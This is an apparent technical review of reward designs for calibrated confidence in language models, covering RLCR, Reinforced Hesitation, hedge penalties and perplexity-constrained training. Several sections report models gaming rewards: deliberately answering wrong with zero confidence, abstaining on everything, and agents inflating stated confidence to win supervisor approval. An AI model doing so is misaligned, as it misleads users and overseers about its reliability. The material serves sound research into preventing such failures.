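*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favor confident answers. The researchers added a random confidence score to each answer in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other. High scores ran from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they did without the scores. The test needs only preference pairs, so a developer can run it on any reward model before using it in training.

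The researchers then proposed two remedies, both variants of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

PPO-M corrects the reward model. It takes an existing reward model and continues its training on four versions of each pair: the better answer with high and with low confidence, and the worse answer with high and with low confidence. The loss is

loss = −log σ( r(better, high) − r(better, low) ) − log σ( r(worse, low) − r(worse, high) )

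Correcting the reward model makes it give higher scores to high confidence on better answers and to low confidence on worse ones. Reinforcement learning then runs as usual with the corrected model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during reinforcement learning:

1. A quarter of the single-turn prompts ask the model to state its confidence as well as its answer.
2. The training program removes the confidence from the reply, and the reward model scores the answer alone. Call this score r̂.
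3. The program keeps a running average of these scores, Δ, in which each new batch has a weight of 10%.
4. The reward becomes r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2.

Suppose the running average is 0.8. An answer with a score of 1.2 gets a reward of 1.52 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 0.88 if it states 0.1. An answer with a score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.08 if the model states 0.9, and 0.72 if it states 0.1.

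Leng and colleagues applied both methods to Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows Llama3-8B's results when it answered without reasoning first. Each cell gives the ECE of stated confidence, then accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 88.4%, 11.0% | 83.9%, 11.9% | 80.3%, 10.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 6.8%, 91.1% | 2.7%, 89.8% | 3.2%, 90.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 17.3%, 76.4% | 12.1%, 77.1% | 4.6%, 77.0% |
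| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 42.5%, 46.5% | 39.9%, 47.0% | 34.9%, 44.6% |
| Object counting | 50.8%, 49.1% | 47.9%, 50.5% | 44.1%, 50.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 40.8%, 50.5% | 38.5%, 50.2% | 33.2%, 48.0% |

ECE fell on all six tests with both methods, though it stayed above 30% on four of them. Average accuracy hardly changed (54.1% for ordinary PPO, 54.4% for PPO-M and 53.6% for PPO-C), but PPO-C lost 2.5 points on professional knowledge. When the model reasoned first, PPO-M did not improve the result on that test (43.3% against 43.1%). Scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, were similar at 8.00 for ordinary PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C.

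ECE improved mostly because the models stated lower confidence overall. Across the six tests in the table, AUROC averaged 0.545 with ordinary PPO, 0.556 with PPO-M and 0.542 with PPO-C, so stated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

The formulas suggest why. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 0.4 above the running average and a 40% chance of scoring 0.4 below it. The expected gap is +0.08, so under PPO-C the expected reward rises steadily with the stated confidence s and is highest at 100%. PPO-M has the same flaw. If 60% of the answers the reward model can't tell apart were the better ones in their pairs, its loss is lowest when high confidence scores 0.405 above low confidence, so high confidence always gets a higher reward. When w is 2, PPO-C also has a side effect at a stated confidence of zero, where the reward equals the running average whatever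 the answer scored. A model that is likely to score poorly can then give up on the answer without lowering its reward.

Neither method needs known right answers, so both are easy to add to ordinary RLHF. But both use the reward model's score as a proxy for correctness. If the reward model gives a fluent falsehood an above-average score, PPO-C rewards the language model for stating it confidently.

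### Adding a scoring rule

When right answers are available, a proper scoring rule can reward honest confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

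where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the model's chance of being right and q is the confidence it states. At a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating either 1 or 0.2 earns 0.20. The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. Because p² rises with that chance, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

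The correctness term is essential. With the Brier score alone, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0. Keeping the correctness term but replacing the Brier score with the log loss, which is also a proper scoring rule, leaves the same problem. At 60%, the honest answer's expected reward is 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, so a deliberate mistake still receives more. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours both accuracy and calibration for any bounded proper scoring rule, as long as correctness has enough weight. Their proof does not cover the log loss because it is unbounded.

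They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a reading test whose answers require facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The "other tests" below are six question sets that the model didn't train on.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
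|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On both sets of tests, the model trained with the correctness reward had an ECE equal to its error rate, as it would if it always stated 100% confidence. RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with accuracy 0.9 points lower. It also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, a much larger gain than PPO-M's. The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, but it requires running a second model of the same size.

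On maths, RLCR was about as accurate as the correctness reward (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The researchers also tried a warm-up of supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples in which another model had analysed the uncertainty. This lowered ECE further, to 0.08, so a developer who checked only maths would have picked this version. But accuracy on tests outside maths fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 47.8% for the pretrained model. The researchers suggest that the warm-up made the model forget some of what it knew.

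Most of the benefit comes from the reward, though reasoning about uncertainty helps. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and average length fell from 249 tokens to 113. When they told the correctness-trained model to include one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's main weakness is on unfamiliar questions. Its ECE of 0.21 there is lower than that of the alternatives but still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

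RLCR also trains only stated confidence. A system that relies on token confidence needs a different reward. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually determined that answer, so the answer token has a probability near 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Reinforcement learning can only favour outputs that the model already produces, and these models rarely gave an answer token a moderate probability. Rewarding correctness raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 80.5% to 83.8% but left ECE at 14.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the answer letters alone brought ECE down to 6.0%, with an accuracy of 81.3%. Yaldiz and colleagues' method, which adjusts the answer token's probability directly during reinforcement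 learning, kept the accuracy of the correctness reward and cut ECE by up to 9 points.

### A similar penalty that rewards exaggeration

A small change to the formula can reverse the incentive. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, suggests adding a penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, |q − correct|. On any single answer this looks sensible, because the penalty is zero when the model is fully confident and right, or has no confidence and is wrong. But the model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. Its expected penalty is

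p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the probability p of being right is 0.6, reporting 60% confidence gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while reporting 100% gives only 0.40. The expected penalty is linear in q, so it is lowest at 100% confidence when p is above one half and at zero when p is below. Squaring the difference makes the expected penalty lowest when q equals p.

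Sahoo also proposes preventing ECE from rising more than a set amount above the reference model's. This limit wouldn't favour exaggeration, but a model could satisfy it by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Both proposals are untested.

Sahoo's experiment examined how training might damage calibration rather than how to repair it. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer that the user had suggested, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for doing neither. Words such as "certainly" and "definitely" earned a smaller bonus. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of token confidence rose from 0.097 before training to 0.103 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%.

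The "collapse" in the title therefore didn't occur, and Sahoo acknowledges that the effect was directional but not significant. But the experiment is only weak evidence that sycophancy training is harmless. Before training, the model had corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, so agreement was rare and the reward had little to reinforce. The MMLU questions also contained no user opinion to agree with.

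### Making mistakes costly and abstention free

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use a simpler reward that doesn't require the model to state a number. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold is 67% for λ = 2, 91% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if λ is below 1.5 and abstain if it is above.

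Telling a model in its prompt that mistakes are penalised has little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, maths, medical and science questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points per mistake. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

Training with the penalty worked much better. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 difficult maths problems, with a separate model trained for each value of λ. The last two columns give the total score per 100 problems if each mistake loses 1 point or 10 points.

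| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, mistakes cost 1 | Score, mistakes cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

With λ = 1, the model lost one point of accuracy and made almost half as many mistakes. With λ = 10, it gave up about 26 right answers per 100 problems to avoid about 9 wrong ones. If the λ = 0 model answered the problems that this model declined, it got about 75% of them right. A user would probably find declining them timid, but it is consistent with the reward, since 75% is well below the threshold of 91%. The developer therefore has to set λ according to how much harm a mistake would actually do, because a larger value prevents more mistakes but also loses more right answers.

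Very large penalties can make a model useless. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything. It probably learned to abstain because it rarely had a 95% chance of being right early in training. The algorithm learns by comparing several replies to the same question, so once all of them abstain, they earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. The model trained with λ = 10 nearly did the same, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80. By step 300 it abstained on only about 10% of them while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones, so stopping at step 80 would have made the method look like a failure.

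The researchers also tried to train one model to adjust to a penalty given in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models, so for now each level of caution needs its own model.

When mistakes carried no penalty, Reinforced Hesitation did as well as a model trained in the style of RLCR that abstained below a confidence threshold. It did better when mistakes were penalized. However, it trains the model only to choose between answering and abstaining, not to distinguish "probably" from "certainly" in the answers it gives.

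### Charging for hedges

For an over-hedging model, the most direct remedy is a penalty on hedges. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has one in its method for training models to describe images. Its judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's description with a reference description, lists the differences and checks each against the image. If the image supports a definite claim, the judge counts a hedge as an error. A second penalty then multiplies the whole reward by

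exp(−c · max(0, n − n_free))

where n is the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "might be", n_free is a free allowance that depends on the length of the description, and c sets the severity. With c = 0.1 and an allowance of two, for example, six such phrases would reduce the reward by a third.

The judge's rule depends on the evidence, so it doesn't penalize justified doubt. The phrase-count penalty can, because once the model has used up its allowance, the penalty applies equally to "possibly" whether the sign being described is blurred or clear. The allowance reduces this problem but can't remove it, since a description of a very unclear image may need more hedges than a description of a sharp one.

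Penalties can also lead a model to omit claims instead of hedging them. When the judge gave each description a single overall score, the model learned to make fewer false claims by leaving out details, and its descriptions became much shorter. Scoring individual claims, with an explicit penalty for missing facts, gave a better balance between accuracy and detail. The comparison was between whole rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hedge penalty.

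A developer could adapt the judge's rule to factual questions by penalizing a hedge only when the reference model answers correctly in nearly every sample. This would discourage needless hedging without hiding real uncertainty, as a general ban on hedging does. The suggestion is untested and requires questions with known answers. It would also need an exception for factual caveats such as "in Scotland the rule is different".

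### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to fail on purpose when the reward favours it, which they call confidence reward hacking. A reward prevents this if reporting honest confidence earns the most, and if the reward for doing so never falls as the chance of being right rises.

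Doubling the Brier term in RLCR is enough to violate the second condition. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. If the log loss replaces the Brier term, the break-even point is about 65%.

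The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The second column gives the threshold for guessing wrong on purpose. If the model's chance of being right is below it, a deliberate mistake earns more reward than an honest attempt.

| Reward | Mistakes pay below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
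| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log loss | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log loss only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern closely matches the theory. Doubling the Brier term eliminated about a sixth of the correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where the model is more often below the break-even point. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with zero confidence.

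The damage also depended on the data. Doubling the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on the BigMath maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on those in DeepMath. A successful pilot on one dataset therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe, though a short algebraic check can.

A safe reward removes the incentive to fail but doesn't guarantee that training goes well. RLCR's reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 1 to 2 points. Another safe reward, a hybrid of the Brier score and the log loss, reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

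Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. RLCR penalizes both equally. The trained models generally leaned in the predicted direction, so developers have some control when false confidence is the greater danger. All the models were small, with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the tests had answers that were either right or wrong.

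Their theory also connects scoring rules with abstention. In the abstention game with threshold t, the penalty for a mistake is t/(1 − t), and the model answers only if its stated confidence q exceeds t. Averaging the rewards over all t from 0 to 1 with weight 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for all levels of risk at once, with more weight on the low thresholds, while Reinforced Hesitation trains it for only one.

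### How far trained confidence transfers

When training makes a model's confidence more accurate, the model might be learning to detect its own mistakes, or it might be learning something easier that usually goes along with being right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) found evidence of both, depending on how close a question was to the training data.

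In one study, researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from topics the models hadn't trained on. The models' stated confidence before training had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04), while their predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73.

The researchers then compared the predictions with the models' output consistency, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency (a correlation of 0.99, against 0.84). On medical questions, where the test topics were less similar to the training topics, it followed consistency more closely (0.94, against 0.81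 for accuracy). When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the predictions followed consistency.

Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy, because a capable model that always gives the same answer is usually right. But like sample agreement, it can't reveal errors the model makes every time. In the medical test, the model's trained confidence was far too high on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option.

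The study trained a probe on the models' internal activations instead of using reinforcement learning, and the models answered without reasoning, so it doesn't prove that RLCR works the same way. If RLCR does, that would explain why its calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 elsewhere. The practical response is to train on checkable questions from every subject in which the model's confidence matters, and to test on subjects left out of training.

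The finding also suggests that confidence training may work less well after heavy sharpening than before it. Preference training makes answers more consistent but doesn't improve their accuracy as much, which weakens the signal that transfers best. Yax and colleagues didn't test whether the order matters.

### When high confidence earns approval

Even a good scoring rule can fail if the model gains something else by sounding confident. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that an AI agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at the same time. The result sounds sweeping, but it depends on several assumptions:

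- The agent reports its confidence before acting, and a supervisor approves or blocks the action according to that report.
- The agent's reward is higher when the supervisor approves.
- Some tasks are beyond what the agent can do reliably.
- Calibration means that the report equals the true chance of success in every case, which is stricter than being right on 70% of all answers given with 70% confidence.

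Suppose the supervisor approves any action with a reported confidence of at least 90%, approval adds 0.2 to the agent's reward, and the Brier score has a weight of 1. If an agent has a 60% chance of success, reporting 90% instead of 60% increases its expected Brier penalty by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, but it gains 0.2 from approval. Under these assumptions, the agent would exaggerate its confidence on every task where its chance of success was between about 45% and 90%.

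If the chance of approval instead rises in proportion to reported confidence, an agent maximizes its reward by overstating its chance of success by w_A/(2w_C), where w_A is the value of approval and w_C is the weight on calibration. With the same numbers, an agent with a 60% chance of success would report 70%. Increasing the weight on calibration reduces the overstatement but never eliminates it.

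Lovén and colleagues tested the five predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment in which they sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest payoff. All five held, and the results were the same on two other model families. This is good evidence that selecting for such a payoff favours inflated reports, but it doesn't show how common such payoffs are.

The trilemma doesn't apply to ordinary question answering, because nothing in the RLCR reward depends on approval. A developer of an agent can also avoid it by accepting less autonomy or by keeping approval out of the training reward. Lovén and colleagues name two solutions, commitment and the separation of roles, which both preserve helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy.

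The mathematics behind the trilemma also applies to reward models, many of which give higher scores to answers that state more confidence. Adding any reward that rises with reported confidence to a proper scoring rule distorts it. Suppose a developer adds a preference score to the RLCR reward, and the reward model gives up to 0.2 extra points in proportion to stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right then maximizes its expected reward by reporting 70%, as in the approval example. A simple fix, used in PPO-C, is to remove the stated confidence before the reward model scores the answer. Confident wording inside the answer could still earn extra points, so the developer would also need to audit the reward model for bias towards or against hedges.

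### Open-ended questions

RLCR, Reinforced Hesitation and the rewards that Tan and colleagues compared all need questions with known right answers. So do the methods of Yaldiz and colleagues and of Yax and colleagues, as well as Sahoo's proposed penalty. Known answers are available for maths, code with tests, multiple-choice questions and short factual questions, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot to write. For the rest, a developer has to choose a substitute for truth, and each substitute misses different errors.

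| Substitute | Used in | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score | PPO-M, PPO-C | Falsehoods that raters like |
| Agreement between the model's own samples | Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback | Errors the model makes every time |
| A judge that checks each claim against evidence | *ClaimDiff-RL* | Whatever the judge or the evidence gets wrong |

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) follows the second approach. It rewards the model for judging its own performance accurately, and trains it to give each sentence a confidence score based on how consistently the model says the same thing across samples, so the method can work without an answer key. But it aims to match the model's wording to its own confidence, which helps the reader only if that confidence matches how often the model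 is right.

Judging individual claims is more promising for long answers, because one essay can contain both certain and doubtful statements. Tan and colleagues mention a method that gives each sentence a confidence score, then uses log loss to reward that score based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. The reward also needs to give some credit for correct and useful content, or the model could raise its score by saying little. Many open-ended questions have no fact to check. For example, there is no agreed outcome for scoring a model's confidence that an argument is persuasive or that a plan suits someone's circumstances, so none of these rewards can calibrate that confidence.

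## Constraining training by held-out perplexity

A developer can keep the ordinary preference reward but limit how much the model's perplexity may rise on a fixed set of held-out text. This requires only text, whereas a reward for accurate confidence requires known answers. Training on log loss made the pretrained model knowledgeable and fairly well calibrated, so a model whose loss has barely risen may have kept most of its knowledge and calibration. A loose version of this idea preserved a good deal of accuracy in OpenAI's experiments, but there is much less reason to expect it to stop over-hedging.

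### The constraint and its multiplier

Let L be the model's average log loss per token on the reference text, L₀ its value before preference training, and ε the rise that the developer will accept. The training problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to L ≤ L₀ + ε

where J(π) is the usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty. Gradient methods can't enforce a limit like this directly, so the developer puts a price on exceeding it. This gives the Lagrangian:

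J(π) − λ(L − L₀ − ε)

The multiplier λ is the price, in reward per nat, and it can't be negative. The training program adjusts the model to raise the Lagrangian, then measures L again and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − L₀ − ε))

Here η sets how quickly the price reacts. In the invented run below, L₀ is 2.00, ε is 0.02 and η is 100.

| Check | L | L minus the limit of 2.02 | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
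| 1 | 2.010 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.035 | +0.015 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.040 | +0.020 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.024 | +0.004 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 2.012 | −0.008 | 3.1 |

While the loss is within the limit, the multiplier λ stays at zero and the constraint has no effect on training. If training converges, the final λ also measures how much reward a looser limit would gain. At λ = 3, raising ε by 0.01 would gain about 0.03 points of reward.

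In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) worked on the reverse problem, minimising the log loss while keeping several rewards above set floors. They found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate and used a logarithmic barrier instead. With one constraint, the barrier acts like a multiplier of μ/s, where s is the room left below the limit and μ is a small number that training gradually reduces. With μ = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.5 when 0.02 nats of room remain and 5 when 0.002 remain, so the constraint takes effect increasingly strongly before the model reaches the limit. Both methods met the constraints in their experiments, but the barrier achieved a lower loss on the task. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best solution for a language model.

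OpenAI's pretraining mix applies the same idea with a fixed coefficient. Ouyang and colleagues added the term γ·E[log π(x)] to the RLHF objective, where x is text from the pretraining data. Apart from length scaling, the average of log π(x) is −L, so the term has the same effect as −λL with a constant λ. They set γ to 27.8, a value that depends on their reward scale and would mean little in another developer's code.

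A fixed weight on the pretraining loss doesn't guarantee any particular loss. When OpenAI's researchers mixed in less pretraining text per step (a data ratio of 4), the loss on the pretraining distribution often rose throughout the run. They settled on a ratio of 8, which doubled the training time. A fixed weight can also be too high, because it keeps pulling the model towards web text after the loss is already low enough.

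### Choosing the text, the limit and the check

The reference text determines which abilities the constraint can protect. Ordinary pretraining text covers the widest range, but private text is less likely to have copies in the pretraining data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI tracks progress between models using a fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase. If training were constrained by perplexity on that dataset, the constraint would protect programming ability better than knowledge of capital cities.

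The text can also be chat answers. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a penalty equal to the trained model's log loss on answers that the reference model wrote. For such text, L₀ is the reference model's loss on its own answers, and

L − L₀ = KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the usual KL divergence with the two models swapped, so it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. It needs no answer key and applies in the format people use.

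Preferred answers from the comparison data are another candidate. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log probabilities. If the preferred answer's log probability falls by 1 nat and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the loss improves even though the model has become less likely to give the preferred answer. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) demonstrated this failure and proposed a regulariser whose budget is similar to the slack ε.

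An ε of 0.02 nats allows a 2% rise in perplexity, since e^0.02 = 1.020. If perplexity starts at 7.39, the limit is 7.54. How strict that is depends on the text. On OpenAI's code dataset, the log-perplexity of new pretrained models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so 0.02 is nearly a year of progress at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one. A pilot run is a better guide for choosing ε than any rule of thumb. The developer trains without the constraint, saves the model at intervals, and records each version's loss and accuracy. The largest rise in loss at which accuracy is still within its margin is a reasonable first value for ε.

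The developer should compute the constraint gradients on one set of documents and measure L on another, because a model can lower its loss on text it trains on by memorising that text. OpenAI's supervised models, for example, began to overfit their demonstrations after a single pass. The measurement set also becomes less reliable over time, because the developer uses it to choose ε, η and the stopping point, so the developer should keep a third set untouched until training ends.

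The measurements of L have to be precise enough for the limit. Suppose the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats from token to token. Measuring the average change to within ±0.002 nats then takes

(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.002)² ≈ 240,000 tokens

and somewhat more in practice, because neighbouring tokens in a document are related. This is cheap, since the model only has to read the text and doesn't generate anything.

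### What the pretraining mix did for InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with and without the mix, so their appendix is the best evidence on whether the mix protects accuracy. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Scores on the two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, measure word overlap with the right answer, and translation scores measure overlap with a human translation.

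| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | RLHF, no mix | RLHF with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, examples in the prompt | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
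| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, examples in the prompt | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RLHF without the mix lowered every score below GPT-3's, by as much as 20 points. The mix raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Without examples in the prompt, it recovered 78% of the lost points on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. DROP and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's, as did SQuADv2 scores unless the prompt included examples.

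Much of the damage on DROP probably came before RLHF, because the model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI started RLHF from slightly different models whose fine-tuning had included some pretraining text. If a developer measures L₀ after supervised fine-tuning, the limit ignores any damage from that stage. Measuring L₀ on the pretrained model includes that damage, but the run may then start above its limit.

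Raters liked the two versions about equally, but the mix lowered some scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. In the standard question-and-answer format, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% without the mix to 69% with it in the large model, and from 52% to 29% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. But under a different prompt, with instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the large model's score rose from 38% to 49%. One possible reason for the lower scores is that web text repeats these misconceptions, so the model must predict them to achieve a low loss on that text.

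Mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising the KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more recovered the performance lost on DROP and SQuADv2 and reduced the reward modestly. The researchers then removed the mix and raised the KL coefficient to 2.0, 100 times its default. Performance on the two benchmarks did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model made little difference. They concluded that the pretraining text itself was critical. This makes sense because a KL penalty compares the models only on answers to the training prompts, which contained very little French.

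The recovery on DROP and SQuADv2 slightly overstates the method's benefit, because OpenAI's researchers used those two datasets to test values of γ. HellaSwag and translation are better checks. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below. An adaptive multiplier would have responded if the loss on the reference text had also risen.

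The mix did not prevent over-hedging, since the 175-billion-parameter model that hedged on the pumpkin question was trained with it. OpenAI published no hedge counts for the versions trained with and without the mix, so it may have made hedging somewhat more or less common.

### Removing the part of an update that raises the loss

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect a reference loss without adding a penalty for it to the training objective. They compute the gradient of the loss on a small set of reference examples, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. They then remove the part of each training step that lies along this direction.

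Suppose a model has only two parameters, the reference gradient is (1, 0), and training proposes a step of (0.03, −0.04). This step would raise the reference loss by about 0.03. Projection changes the step to (0, −0.04), which leaves the reference loss unchanged to first order, meaning when the step is small enough for the loss to be roughly linear. With several reference losses, the method removes the part of the step along each of their gradients. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining step points in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest while leaving every reference loss unchanged to first order.

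Projection differs slightly from the limit L ≤ L₀ + ε. It removes decreases in the reference loss as well as increases, so it would cancel the improvement from a step of (−0.03, −0.04). It also doesn't measure the total rise in loss. The loss can still increase gradually over a long run, because each step has a small second-order effect and the gradients go out of date between refreshes.

The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples. They took their reference examples from UltraFeedback, a helpfulness dataset, and HaluEval, a truthfulness dataset. The table shows results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. "General data" means mixing in 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. This resembles the pretraining mix, but uses instructions and answers instead of raw text. StrongReject measures safety, IFEval measures instruction-following,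 and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With general data | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
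| Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 94.5 |

Projection kept nearly all of the safety gain, while using general data lost a large part of it. Instruction-following recovered almost completely in Qwen but remained ten points down in Llama. Qwen's MMLU score fell by 2.9 points with projection, twice as much as without it, so protecting two reference losses didn't preserve the knowledge that MMLU tests.

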